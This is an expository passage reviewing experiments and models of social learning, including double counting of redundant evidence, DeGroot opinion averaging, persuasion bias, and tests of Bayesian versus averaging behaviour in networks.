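By the last period, the average entry was more than 600 away from zero, while the correct sum was usually between 10 and 70. Participants earned £14.93 on average and would have earned £18.32 by entering their own signals. In the last three periods, they earned £8.90 and would have earned £16.60. They would have earned the most by discarding 98 percent of what they inferred from others. According to Eyster and colleagues, no earlier experiment had found that watching others harmed people on average.

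Many participants also overlooked an obvious warning sign. No signal can exceed 100 in absolute value, so an entry of −584 should astonish a participant who thinks that others enter only their own signals. Some participants apparently reacted to such entries by entering much smaller numbers, but too few did this to stop the others from entering extreme ones.

### Playing by the book among people who don't

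The participants who knew the correct rule were not safe either. In one game, the entries in the first five periods added up to −18, −72, −230, −234 and −1,174. The signals behind them came to only −12. In the last period, a participant with a signal of +10 applied the textbook weights without a slip:

−1,174 − 3(−234) + 9(−230) − 27(−72) + 81(−18) + 10 = −2,046

The correct answer for one participant was −2. Another participant, with a signal of −4, naively added up everything and entered −1,732, when the correct answer was −16. The first participant was more sophisticated but further from the correct answer.

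The textbook weights recover the signals only if every earlier player has used them too. In this game some had not, and the large weights multiplied their mistakes. The player who entered −2,046 understood that others' entries repeat the same evidence. Her mistake was to assume that others understood it too, which is rung D of the ladder. Naive people, by contrast, go wrong because they drop that assumption.

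In the single line, the same mistake cost almost nothing. Participants who followed the textbook rule there earned £19.28, and would have earned only 5 pence more by discounting what they inferred from others' choices by 10 percent, the best amount.

Eyster and colleagues compared two models to test whether people allow for others' mistakes. In the first, people make errors but believe that nobody else does. In the second, they know that others err as much as they do, and they discount what they see. The first model fits better when people move one at a time (log-likelihood −2,515 against −2,707). The second fits better when four people move at once (−3,679 against −4,004), which suggests that people in that setting took others' mistakes into account.

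That second result is weaker than it looks, because almost any model that shrinks the textbook weights will fit better. Those weights go up to 81 and apply to entries that are already inflated, so they predict answers in the thousands. The best-fitting model shrinks the weights so much that each earlier entry gets less than 1 percent. Participants gave earlier entries far more weight than that. The median participant added 2.8 times the previous period's average entry to her own signal, when about 0.6 times would have been right.

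### Double counting without other people

People may double-count overlapping evidence whatever its source, so these results may not reflect a failure to think about other people's minds. Enke and Zimmermann (2013) tested this in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* by using machines instead of people as the sources of evidence.

Participants estimated the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and the reports of three mechanical intermediaries, each of which averaged A's estimate with one of the other three. In one round, the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6.

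Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows that A said 12 can calculate the other original estimates from the intermediaries' reports. The first intermediary reported 10.5, so B must have said 2 × 10.5 − 12 = 9. Averaging the four original estimates gives 7.75, while averaging the four numbers on the screen gives 9.9, which is too close to A's 12. As in London, the participant has to subtract a source she has already counted.

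Enke and Zimmermann measure the error on a scale where 0 means a person fully corrects for the overlap and 1 means she ignores it. In the published version (2019), the median was 0.68 for those who saw overlapping reports and 0.05 for those who saw the original estimates. Tripling the stakes made no difference. When Enke and Zimmermann divided the participants into two types, about one in six was close to 0 and the rest averaged 0.79.

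These participants could correct reports that were individually distorted, and had trouble only when the distortion came from an overlap between reports. When the intermediaries multiplied the estimates by 1.5 instead of averaging them, nearly everyone corrected for it. When machines added a known amount to the averaged reports, participants subtracted that amount but then treated the averages as independent.

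Most could also do the arithmetic once they thought of it. The median fell to 0.09 among participants who saw an on-screen hint to "think carefully about what the intermediaries do". It fell to zero when the instructions advised participants to work out the average of the computers' estimates, and also in a simpler version of the task. Trading did not have the same effect. In experimental markets where traders learned the true value after every round, the median among those with overlapping reports was 0.69, and prices were too high or too low in the direction expected from double counting.

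The instructions explained what the machine did, so participants could not have misjudged how it worked, yet the median participant removed only about a third of the overlap. Much of the redundancy neglect in London may therefore involve no false belief about other people. Enke and Zimmermann also mention an experiment by Grebe, Schmid and Stiehler in which the predecessors were computers that followed a known rational rule. People still overestimated how much independent information each computer's choice contained.

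This supports Eyster and Rabin's view of naive inference as a failure of attention. It also makes double counting poor evidence against rung D as a belief. An experiment would have to show participants the same numbers twice, once from machines and once from other participants, to measure how much of the error is specific to people.

### Fewer neighbours, better guesses

The network theory in the last section gives another way to look for double counting, without identifying each person's rule. If people are naive, those late in a line should do worse when everyone can see more predecessors. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2019) tested this with 1,040 people on Amazon's online labour platform.

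Dasaratha and He had groups of 40 people guess in turn which of two equally likely states was true. Each person had a private signal that was right 69 percent of the time and saw some of the earlier guesses. The chance of seeing any given earlier guess was 25 percent in sparse networks and 75 percent in dense ones. Participants knew these percentages but not who had seen whose guesses. Before collecting any data, the researchers chose the accuracy of the last eight people in each group as their measure.

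| Accuracy late in the line | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Own signal alone | 69% | 69% |
| Actual, last eight people | 78% | 73% |
| Naive model, 40th person | 88% | 78% |
| Bayesian model, 40th person | – | At least 97% |

Watching others raised accuracy by 8.7 percentage points in sparse networks and by 4.1 in dense ones. The difference of 4.6 points has a standard error of about 2, so the two-to-one ratio is uncertain. But Bayesians would be almost perfect in dense networks, so they could not do much better in sparse ones than in dense ones.

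Dasaratha and He calculated that the 40th person would be right 97 percent of the time if everyone made the best possible use of just their own signal and the most recent guess they could see. People could do this without working out how the earlier guesses were connected. The participants had far more information than that, but were right about three times in four.

People followed others about equally often in both kinds of network. The last eight people went against their own signal 138 times in sparse networks and 136 times in dense ones, out of 1,040 choices in each. When they did, they were right 82 percent of the time in sparse networks and 71 percent in dense ones. The guesses they followed were less reliable in dense networks, where everyone had been watching the same early people.

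Over the whole experiment, participants went against their own signal only 37 percent as often as naive people would. So they gave others' choices too little weight, as in the herding experiments, but still double-counted the evidence behind them.

A follow-up removed the overlap. The first 32 people in each group saw only their own signals, and the last eight saw some of those 32 guesses. Accuracy was now higher in dense networks (73 percent) than in sparse ones (68 percent), so it is unlikely that long lists of guesses merely confused people in the first experiment. But accuracy in the sparse networks was slightly lower than a person could achieve with her own signal alone. The early guesses were also much less reliable than in the first experiment, with 82 percent matching the person's signal rather than 94 percent.

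Dasaratha and He note that their results don't require everybody to be naive. If some people are sophisticated but wrongly believe that everyone else is too, they won't correct the naive people's mistakes, and the first few guesses may still sway the group. The London player who entered −2,046 was sophisticated and wrongly believed that the others were too.

### When repeated evidence helps

*Learning Through Imitation* reports that people did better when they saw others' guesses as well as the evidence, whereas all the earlier results suggest they would do better seeing the evidence alone. Groups of eight tried to find out whether an urn held six red balls and four green ones or the reverse. In each of 20 rounds, they guessed and then each received a new ball from the urn. Some groups saw all eight balls after every round. Others saw the balls and everyone's guesses, and a table on the screen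 recorded everything.

A Bayesian would count the balls and ignore others' guesses, which add no information beyond the balls. She would be right more than 99 percent of the time by the last round, whether or not she saw the guesses. Participants who saw the guesses were right about 5 percentage points more often than those who didn't, and they agreed with one another more. If people counted guesses as extra evidence, seeing them should have made participants less accurate.

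The 5-point estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 2.8. Only 82 people took part without seeing guesses, all in three online sessions, while half the sessions with guesses were in a laboratory. However, the researchers compared online and laboratory sessions of the same kind and found no difference.

They attribute the gain to people's mistakes in using the balls. When the numbers of red and green balls were close, participants who saw only balls chose the leading colour 73 percent of the time, and those who also saw guesses chose it 79 percent of the time. When one colour was far ahead, people paid almost no attention to the guesses. Guesses that repeat the same evidence can still help because people don't all make the same mistakes in reading it. If seven people each pick the leading colour 73 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will pick it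 91 percent of the time.

A simple model fits this behaviour well:

chance of guessing red = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βS + γA)))

S is the lead of red balls over green, scaled down as the number of balls grows, and A is the last guess of one randomly chosen group member, +1 for red and −1 for green. With public balls, β (beta) is about 1.27 and γ (gamma) is about 0.65. When there are as many red balls as green, a participant copies that group member 66 percent of the time. When red is far ahead, S is large and the group member's guess hardly matters.

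So giving weight to redundant guesses isn't always redundancy neglect. A person who knows she may miscount has good reason to consider others' conclusions if she thinks they use evidence reasonably well. The data can't show that participants reasoned this way, because someone who copies out of habit would benefit just as much.

A few people clearly noticed the repetition. One wrote that the others were "guessing based on the same information I was" and did not look at their guesses. More than two thirds of the people who described the guesses as redundant had scored well on a short reasoning test. But people who responded more to others when the colours were close were right more often. Among high scorers, they were right 91 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the rest. Among low scorers, the figures were 86 and 70 percent. People who responded more may also have been more attentive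 in general, so the guesses may not account for the whole difference.

In London, by contrast, later participants never saw the earlier signals, so one person's inflated total fed into the next person's. Two features of this experiment limit how far a mistake can grow. Everyone saw eight new balls each round, and people could only guess red or green, however sure they were.

In further sessions, participants saw their own balls and the others' guesses but not the others' balls. They were still right about 8 percentage points more often than people who saw only their own balls, but about 8 points less often than people who saw everyone's. In these sessions, groups of eight did no better than groups of four. Double counting could explain this, but Bayesians would not have gained much from the extra guesses either. By the last round, they would have been right 90 percent of the time in groups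 of eight and 86 percent in groups of four.

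## What does averaging other people's opinions assume about them?

People who talk to the same friends day after day face a harder problem than people in a line, because the opinions they hear may contain their own earlier ones. The best-known model of such conversations, which the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, does not account for this. In every round, each person replaces her opinion with a weighted average of her own and her neighbours' latest opinions, and the weights never change. The rule leaves out how the neighbours formed their opinions, but we can work out what must be true of them for averaging to work well.

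### How opinions settle

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo want to know what share of the balls in a large urn is black. Each has drawn ten balls. Ada drew nine black balls, and Ben and Cleo drew three each, so their first estimates are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. Ada talks to both Ben and Cleo, but Ben and Cleo don't talk to each other. Each row of the table gives the weights that one person uses.

| | On Ada's opinion | On Ben's | On Cleo's |
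|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Ben | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cleo | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

If T is this table, written as a matrix, and p(t) is the list of opinions in round t, DeGroot's rule is

p(t) = T p(t − 1), and therefore p(t) = Tᵗ p(0)

According to the survey *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014), DeGroot's contribution was to apply standard results about Markov chains, which describe random movement from place to place, to a social setting. These results show when people will end up agreeing regardless of their initial opinions. If everyone in a network pays at least indirect attention to everyone else, the only other requirement is that the lengths of the network's closed loops have no common divisor above 1. Two people who each adopt the other's opinion don't meet this requirement, so they keep swapping opinions forever. The requirement is met if at least one person in the network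 gives her own opinion some weight.

The consensus is a weighted average of the starting opinions. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, call each person's weight in it her influence. If s is the list of influences, then s = sT, so people are influential if influential people listen to them. In the example, Ben's influence is a quarter of Ada's plus half of his own, which makes it half of Ada's. The same is true of Cleo's, so the influences are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the consensus is

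1/2 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.3 + 1/4 × 0.3 = 0.6

The three reach it in one round, but only because Ben and Cleo started from the same estimate. If the three had started from 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, they would have moved to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, and the gap between Ben and Cleo would have halved in every round.

Of the thirty balls they drew, fifteen were black, so the best estimate is 0.5. The answer 0.6 would be right if Ada had drawn twenty balls instead of ten, since 24 out of 40 would then be black. It would also be right if Ben and Cleo had looked at the same ten balls, since 12 out of only 20 would then be black. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) gives the general formula for the influences that minimise the error when people's opinions overlap in this way. Any set of influences is therefore right for some distribution of evidence, but in DeGroot's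 model the influences depend only on who listens to whom.

### Right once, then wrong

DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, model people who fail to account for possible repetition in what they hear. As Golub and Jackson explain, their model gives averaging a Bayesian justification, but only for the first round. Each person receives a signal equal to the truth plus a normally distributed error. The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its error. Someone who hears several independent signals and knows nothing else should average them, with

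weight on a signal = its precision / total precision of all the signals she has

For draws from an urn, precision is proportional to the number of balls drawn. Ben's equal weights are therefore correct, but Ada gives her own ten balls as much weight as twenty. Putting 1/3 on each opinion would remove her mistake.

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Round 1, averaging or Bayes | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
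| Round 2, averaging | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Final consensus, averaging | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Round 2 onwards, Bayes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After one round, Ada has used all thirty balls and has the right answer. A Bayesian would stop there, and Ben and Cleo would adopt her answer if they knew that she had listened to both of them. But Ada averages again, treating their 0.6 as new information even though each of them got it by averaging in her earlier 0.9. This moves her away from the right answer.

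DeMarzo and colleagues call this error persuasion bias. It resembles naive inference in a line, except that a person may count her own evidence twice. According to an earlier version of their work, *A Model of Persuasion* (2000), people behave as if they believed that those they listen to were a representative sample of everyone with valuable information.

Even a person who mistook every opinion for new evidence shouldn't keep using the same weights. If Ben thought that Ada brought ten new balls to each round, his opinion would rest on twenty balls after the first round and thirty after the second, so the weight he gives her should fall from 1/2 to 1/3 and then to 1/4. For this reason, *Consensus and Disagreement* (2023) calls DeGroot's rule only "quasi-Bayesian". Constant weights would make sense if Ada's evidence grew as fast as Ben's and never overlapped with it, which can't be true of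 two people who keep talking to each other.

Persuasion bias also makes influence depend on connections as well as accuracy. Ada drew no more balls than the others, yet even with equal weights her influence is 3/7. The bias also lines up opinions on many separate issues along a single "left-right" spectrum, and the first table of weights shows how this can happen. After one round, Ada's opinion is exactly halfway between Ben's and Cleo's, whatever the three thought at first. If they discuss taxes, schools and foreign policy, she becomes a moderate on all three, even if her original views were extreme and unrelated. The remaining disagreement then reflects who talks to whom rather than what anyone first believed.

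### When a large crowd is right anyway

Golub and Jackson asked when such people still find the truth. In their model, each person starts with one independent signal that is right on average, and everybody averages until they agree. They call a growing society wise if its consensus gets arbitrarily close to the truth as more people join. They proved that a society is wise if and only if the influence of its most influential person shrinks to zero as it grows. Individual errors then cancel out, even though the consensus gives some signals more weight than others. Dasaratha and He found a similar condition for naive people in a line.

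Ada's circle fails this test however large it becomes. Suppose Ada puts half her weight on her own opinion and spreads the other half over everyone else's, while each of them puts half on his own opinion and half on hers. Her influence is then 1/2 however many others there are. If all signals are equally precise, the consensus is always less accurate than a simple average of four people's signals.

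Paying less attention to Ada need not help. If the others give her opinion a weight of a and she gives theirs a total weight of b, her influence is

a / (a + b)

If both weights are 1 percent, she still has half the influence. She loses it only if the others listen to her much less than she listens to them.

A person can be influential without a large audience. Suppose people stand in a row, and each puts three quarters of her weight on the person before her and one quarter on the person after. The first person puts the three quarters on herself instead. Only one other person listens to her directly, but in a long row her influence is close to 2/3, because everyone else gives most weight to the person before them and so her opinion is passed down the row.

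Golub and Jackson give two conditions that together rule out such cases. No small group may receive vastly more attention from outsiders than it gives them, and no sizeable group may ignore nearly all of society. When attention is mutual and people weight all their neighbours equally, a person's influence is proportional to their number of neighbours. A society is then wise as long as the largest share of links held by any one person shrinks to zero as the society grows.

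A group that agrees quickly is not necessarily accurate. If everyone copies one person, they agree at once on her opinion, even if it is wrong. Agreement takes very long when everyone gives nearly all the weight to their own opinion and spreads the rest evenly among the others, but in a large society the opinion they reach is accurate.

The wisdom result assumes that everybody starts with a signal, which is true for few questions. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) lets some people start with no opinion. A signal's weight then depends roughly on how many people are closer to its owner than to any other informed person, with well-connected people counting for more. An informed person surrounded by uninformed ones can therefore gain a lot of influence. Even in networks that pass Golub and Jackson's test, people's final opinions may reflect only a fraction of the available information.

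### Averaging probabilities

Averaging seems natural when people estimate the share of black balls, because pooling two samples does give an average. It seems much stranger when their opinions are probabilities. In the two-urn task, suppose Ada and Ben each draw a black ball, a signal with accuracy 0.75, and each put the chance of urn 1 at 0.75. Averaging their opinions still gives 0.75, while Bayes' rule gives 0.90. A person who averages can never end up more confident than the most confident person in the average, so she treats agreement as no evidence.

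Two Bayesians with the same prior should not make a rule of averaging their probabilities, unless they always agree anyway. Suppose the midpoint between Ada's and Ben's probabilities were always the correct probability given all the information they have between them. By the martingale property, Ada must expect the correct probability to equal her own on average, so she must expect Ben's to equal hers on average too. His probability is then hers plus some variation that she can't predict. By the same argument, hers is his plus some variation that he can't predict. Each probability would have to vary more than the other, which is impossible unless the extra variation is zero and the two never differ. Unequal weights lead to the same conclusion.

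DeGroot later worked with Dawid and Mortera on whether several standard formulas for combining experts' probabilities, including the linear average, are coherent. His co-authors completed the paper after his death, and it appeared in 1995.

Averaging makes more sense if the neighbours have all seen the same evidence and make random mistakes in reading it. If three people look at one ball and say 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85, the average is a good estimate of the probability that the ball justifies. In Çelen and colleagues' belief-error model, people's beliefs scatter around the Bayesian answer in this way. Someone who averages probabilities therefore behaves as if she doubted that others apply Bayes' rule accurately to their private signals (rung B of the ladder), and as if they had no evidence that she lacks.

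### Bayes' rule for one's own evidence, averaging for the rest

In DeGroot's original model, nobody learns anything new after the start. Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues (2012), in *Non-Bayesian social learning*, developed a hybrid in which people keep receiving private signals. *Aggregate Observational Distinguishability is Necessary and Sufficient for Social Learning*, by Molavi and Jadbabaie, describes the steps. In each round, a person applies Bayes' rule to her own new signal, then averages the result with her neighbours' beliefs. If Ada starts at 0.5 and draws a black ball, she first moves to 0.75. If Ben is still at 0.5 and she weights their beliefs equally, she ends the round at 0.625.

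A group of this kind can find a truth that none of its members could find alone. Suppose Ada and Ben are trying to identify which of three urns is in use. Ada's signals can show only whether it is urn 1, and Ben's only whether it is urn 3. Their combined signals are enough to identify any of the three, and both eventually learn the answer if they keep listening to each other.

A dominant person does less harm here than in Golub and Jackson's model. Ada's influence may still be 1/2, but she now receives an endless series of signals instead of a single sample that happened to mislead her, and the errors in those signals cancel out over time.

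In *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2018) replaced the assumed formula with axioms, which are general requirements on how people treat their neighbours' beliefs. Under the main axiom, imperfect recall, a person's new belief may depend on what she and her neighbours believed in the last round, but not on anything they believed earlier. She treats her neighbours' current beliefs as a complete summary of the information available to her and ignores how or why they formed them.

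This departs from Bayes' rule even when there are only two people. Ada can work out Ben's latest signal only by comparing what he believes today with what he believed yesterday. To do that, a Bayesian may have to give yesterday's belief a negative weight, which is another case of anti-imitation. With imperfect recall, Ada can't subtract yesterday's belief.

The other axioms concern problems with at least three possible states:

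- **Label neutrality:** renaming the urns makes no difference.
- **Monotonicity:** if a neighbour becomes more confident of one urn, and of no other, so does she.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the odds she gives urn 1 against urn 2 depend only on the odds that she and her neighbours gave those two urns before.

With imperfect recall, these imply a log-linear rule. For each pair of urns,

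new log-odds = log-odds of own latest signal + weighted sum of her own and her neighbours' last log-odds

DeGroot's average breaks the last axiom. Suppose Ada gives the three urns probabilities of 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10, and Ben gives them 0.18, 0.72 and 0.10. Their views of urns 1 and 2 are opposed, and averaging puts the odds between those urns at 1:1. If Ben then becomes 90 percent sure of urn 3, and gives urns 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.02 and 0.08, he still considers urn 2 four times as likely as urn 1. But the averages for urns 1 and 2 are now 0.37 and 0.13, so the odds rise to nearly 3:1 in favour of urn 1. A log-linear rule with equal weights keeps the odds at 1:1.

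Molavi and colleagues get averaging by replacing that axiom with separability, which requires the probability a person assigns to urn 1 to depend only on the probabilities that she and her neighbours assigned to it. Both axioms seem reasonable, and it is hard to see why people would obey one and not the other.

### How much weight in total?

In the long run, the total weight a person gives to past beliefs, including her own, matters more than which of these formulas she uses. If log-linear weights add up to 1, she keeps her belief whenever all her neighbours share it. Molavi and colleagues prove that everyone then learns the truth, provided the group's signals together can reveal it and every member pays attention, directly or indirectly, to every other member. DeGroot averages lead to the truth under the same conditions. People still learn the truth if they listen to each other less over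 time, as long as the weights shrink more slowly than 1/t, where t is the number of rounds.

If everyone's weights add up to the same number above 1, early signals count for more and more, and the group may become certain of something false even though good evidence keeps arriving. This would happen to Ada and Ben if each added the other's log-odds to their own in every round, as people do when they assume their sources are independent. If the weights add up to less than 1, old evidence counts for less and less and nobody ever becomes certain, much like the people in Evdokimov and Garfagnini's experiments who neglected their priors.

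But weights that add up to 1 make learning slow. Molavi and colleagues show that with log-linear rules, the speed of learning is an average of how informative each member's signals are, weighted by influence. With p = 0.75, three balls in four point towards the truth and one points away, so each draw moves a person's log-odds towards the truth by half a ball's worth of evidence on average. Three Bayesians who could see all the balls would gain one and a half balls' worth in each round. Three people who use the log-linear rule each gain half a ball's worth, so watching others doesn't make their confidence grow any faster than it would alone. It does make them less likely to be misled by an unlucky run of balls, because each person's belief averages over everyone's draws.

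Both hybrids keep Bayes' rule for private signals. Molavi and colleagues do so because people know what their own signals mean but may not be able to work out what a neighbour's belief is based on, and because the assumption ensures that any failure to learn comes from how people use social information. They add that treating private signals differently would not change the log-linear form of the social rule.

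It is less clear what people in these models believe about how others update. They take a neighbour's belief at face value, which is reasonable if he interprets his signals correctly. If Ada thinks that Ben is careless, she can give his opinion less weight. But if she knows that he is too cautious, and says 0.68 after a ball that justifies 0.75, she may need to adjust his opinion upwards. She can't do this by averaging when her own opinion is below 0.68, because an average always lies between the opinions that go into it. A log-linear rule could make the correction by giving his opinion a weight above 1, but this risks making the group certain of something false.

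### A rule without a model of other people

Averaging "may seem naive and arbitrary", according to *Social Learning in a Changing World* (2011), and economists often prefer models in which people make the best use of their beliefs instead of following a fixed rule. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) similarly describes averaging as a simple heuristic that was not designed to solve inference problems. Molavi and colleagues add that such heuristics are often only loosely connected to the behaviour meant to motivate them, and that their predictions may depend on the exact formula.

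The axioms answer the worry about the formula. Molavi and colleagues consider a family of rules that combine probabilities by a generalised mean:

(weighted sum of each probability raised to the power ξ)^(1/ξ)

The results are then rescaled to add up to 1. DeGroot's average is the case ξ = 1, and the log-linear rule is the limit as ξ approaches 0. If the weights add up to 1, people learn the truth for any ξ between −1 and 1. Outside that range, learning can fail, depending on the network and signals. DeGroot's rule is therefore one of many in this family that lead people to the truth, although it lies at the edge of the range.

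People often defend heuristics by saying that full rationality is even less plausible. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a 2021 survey, argues that being rational is so demanding when people interact repeatedly in a network that heuristics are often the more interesting case. Golub and Jackson concede that fixed weights are rigid and offer the model as a tractable first approximation.

Neither defence gives people a model of one another. If Ada discovers that Ben has only been repeating what she told him, imperfect recall means she can use the discovery only by changing her weights, and the model doesn't explain how she would do that. The omission also matters if Dan joins the group and never changes his mind. If the others go on averaging and each gives him even a tiny weight, directly or through someone else, they all end up with his opinion. So averaging is safe only among people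 who also average. *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (2021), which appeared in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2025, proposes a more robust variant in which a person moves only as far as she must to come within a small distance of her neighbours' average.

If one person mishears another's opinion, the error spreads as people average, and nobody goes back to the original evidence to remove it. *Consensus and Disagreement* therefore studies a rule that mixes a person's first opinion back in at every round. A Bayesian who heard everything correctly would have no reason to do this, since her current opinion already takes the first one into account.

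One way to fully justify fixed weights is to assume that the truth changes over time. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) shows that Bayesians can then end up using a rule like DeGroot's. Old evidence goes out of date, so a person's own opinion doesn't keep getting more reliable relative to the latest news from her neighbours, and the weight she gives them need not fall. But this supports averaging only for questions whose answers change, such as what a price will be tomorrow, and not for questions with a fixed answer, such as which urn the computer picked.

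Much of the newest work takes averaging as given. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) uses it as the baseline for social learning, and *Messaging strategies and the emergence of echo chambers in collective decision-making* (2026) compares it with a model in which people pass on their raw observations instead of their opinions. Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation*, come closer to a new foundation for averaging. In their model people still average, but each chooses how much weight to put on her own opinion, given the weights others put on theirs.

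In the example with the thirty balls, Ada would do best to put no weight on her own opinion. If Ben and Cleo keep their half-and-half weights and she averages what they tell her, all three have an influence of 1/3, and the consensus is 0.5, the correct answer. Her ten balls still count because what Ben and Cleo tell her already reflects her earlier opinion. But to see that this is her best choice, she has to know how Ben and Cleo form their opinions, which DeGroot's rule leaves out.

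## Do people in networks learn like Bayesians or like averagers?

In a network, someone who averages her neighbours' opinions often makes the same choices as a Bayesian, who works out what those opinions are based on. Experimenters therefore need situations in which the two would choose differently. In such situations, villagers in India nearly always chose as averagers would, and students in Mexico City did so about half the time. In a newer experiment with larger groups, neither rule fitted well, mainly because people changed their minds less often than either rule predicts.

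### Where the two rules differ

In most network experiments, each person sees only one ball but guesses again in every round, after seeing their neighbours' earlier guesses. When people can only name an urn, DeGroot's rule becomes a majority vote. An averager counts her own last guess and those of her neighbours, then picks the more popular urn, or keeps her guess if there is a tie.

Under both rules, people follow their own ball in round 1. In round 2, both averagers and Bayesians go with the majority, because a Bayesian knows that each neighbour's first guess reveals one ball. The rules can differ only from round 3 onwards, and they normally never do if everybody sees everybody else. Long-run beliefs don't distinguish the rules well either. Dasaratha and He point out that averagers and Bayesians end up with similar beliefs when people can state exact opinions.

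The rules can lead to different guesses in the following network of seven people. Ada sees everyone's guesses. The other six form three pairs (Ben and Cleo, Dan and Eve, Fay and Gus), and each of them sees only Ada and the other member of the pair. The computer has picked urn 1. Ben, Cleo, Dan and Fay draw black balls, which favour urn 1, and the other three draw white ones. The table shows which urn each person guesses.

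| | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eve | Fay | Gus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, both rules | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Round 2, both rules | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Round 3, all Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Round 3, all averagers | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

After round 1, Ada has seen four guesses for urn 1 and three for urn 2, so she switches to urn 1. Dan has seen only his own guess, Eve's and Ada's, and switches to urn 2.

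In round 3, a Bayesian Dan realises that Ada's second guess reflects all seven balls, and copies it. An averaging Dan counts two votes for urn 2 (his own and Eve's) against Ada's one, and keeps guessing urn 2. An averaging Ada counts four votes for urn 2 against three and abandons the right answer, although nobody has drawn another ball. After that, no averager changes their guess, so five of the seven stay on the wrong urn even though only three drew a misleading ball.

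Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, call a group like Dan and Eve a clan, meaning that each member has at least as many links inside the group as outside it. Once a clan of averagers agrees, outsiders can never outvote it. If people could state exact opinions, a small change in Ada's would still shift Dan's a little, but a vote hides small changes. Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated this kind of voting on the social networks of 75 Indian villages, with signals right 60 percent of the time. On average, between a fifth and a quarter of people got stuck on the wrong answer.

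### Villagers and students

Chandrasekhar and colleagues ran their experiment with 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, in 2011 and with 350 undergraduates at ITAM, a leading university in Mexico City, in 2017. Participants played in groups of seven on three networks chosen to distinguish Bayesians from averagers. Each participant saw a drawing of the whole network and one ball, which was right with probability 5/7. Games lasted six rounds on average. Villagers earned 20 rupees for taking part and another 100 if their guess in one randomly chosen round was right. The two payments together were just under a day's wage.

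The table shows how often participants departed from what Bayesians would do if they knew that everyone else was Bayesian too.

| Departure from Bayes' rule | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| A clan stays stuck on a wrong answer that Bayesians would have dropped | 95% | 30% |
| Someone who could already tell which colour most people drew changes her guess, as an averager would | 95% | 60% |
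| Someone fails to copy a neighbour who sees everything she sees and more | 83% | 55% |

Averaging predicts 100 percent in the first two rows. The figures for students are imprecise. The 30 percent figure, for example, comes from 33 cases and has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

Stuck clans are weaker evidence of averaging than they seem, because a group that agrees on a wrong answer will also stay there if its members never change their minds. The second row addresses this objection by covering people in Ada's position in round 3, who would have done better to keep their answer. Nearly all the villagers in that position switched to match their neighbours.

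The third row is less reliable. In *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"*, Agranov, Gillen and Persitz showed that copying a better-informed neighbour is optimal only if that neighbour is also better informed than all of one's other neighbours, which is a stricter condition than Chandrasekhar and colleagues had stated. Some of the people who did not copy may therefore have been right.

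### Bayesians who know that others may average

Chandrasekhar and colleagues also estimated a model in which each player is Bayesian with probability π and an averager otherwise. The Bayesians know π and the shape of the network, but have to work out the players' balls and types from the guesses they see. With seven people, there are 128 possible sets of balls and 128 possible sets of types, or 16,384 combinations. Calculations of this kind grow so quickly that Dasaratha and He, in their experiment on network density, compared the accuracy of whole groups instead of testing individual moves.

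Suppose Dan is such a Bayesian. Ada's second guess matches the majority of all seven balls whether she is a Bayesian or an averager, so he copies it. If she then switches back to urn 2 in round 3, he concludes that she is an averager and ignores the change. A Bayesian who was certain that everyone else was Bayesian could not explain her switch.

The estimated share of Bayesians, π, is 0.1 for the villagers in Karnataka (standard error 0.13) and 0.5 for the students in Mexico City (standard error 0.18). So the data are consistent with no Bayesians among the villagers, and with anything from a small minority to a large majority among the students. The gap between the two estimates is about 1.8 times its standard error. The two populations differ more clearly in how their stuck clans behave than in their estimates of π.

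In this model, π is both the share of Bayesians and what the Bayesians believe that share to be. A Bayesian villager would expect nine in ten of the others to be averagers. Chandrasekhar and colleagues' estimate of this belief relies on the assumption that it is correct. Their model excludes a Bayesian student who wrongly thinks that everyone else is Bayesian too, and it does not specify what averagers believe.

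The Bayesians in the model also assume that nobody slips, although in both places about 13 percent of second guesses went against the majority the player could see. Allowing for slips would lengthen a one-second calculation to about 377 million years. Because the model rules slips out, it treats some real guesses as impossible, and in 58 percent of the sessions at least one player had seen such guesses by round 4. When Chandrasekhar and colleagues used only individual choices from the first three rounds, they got similar estimates, 0.1 and 0.4.

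### Does it matter whether people know the network?

An averager needs to know only what her neighbours guessed, so telling her who else is linked to whom shouldn't change her guesses. Grimm and Mengel (2020) tested this with groups of seven in *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks*. Some participants knew only who their own neighbours were, some also knew how many links people in the network had, and some saw the whole network. The share of correct guesses depended on what participants knew about the network, which plain averaging can't explain.

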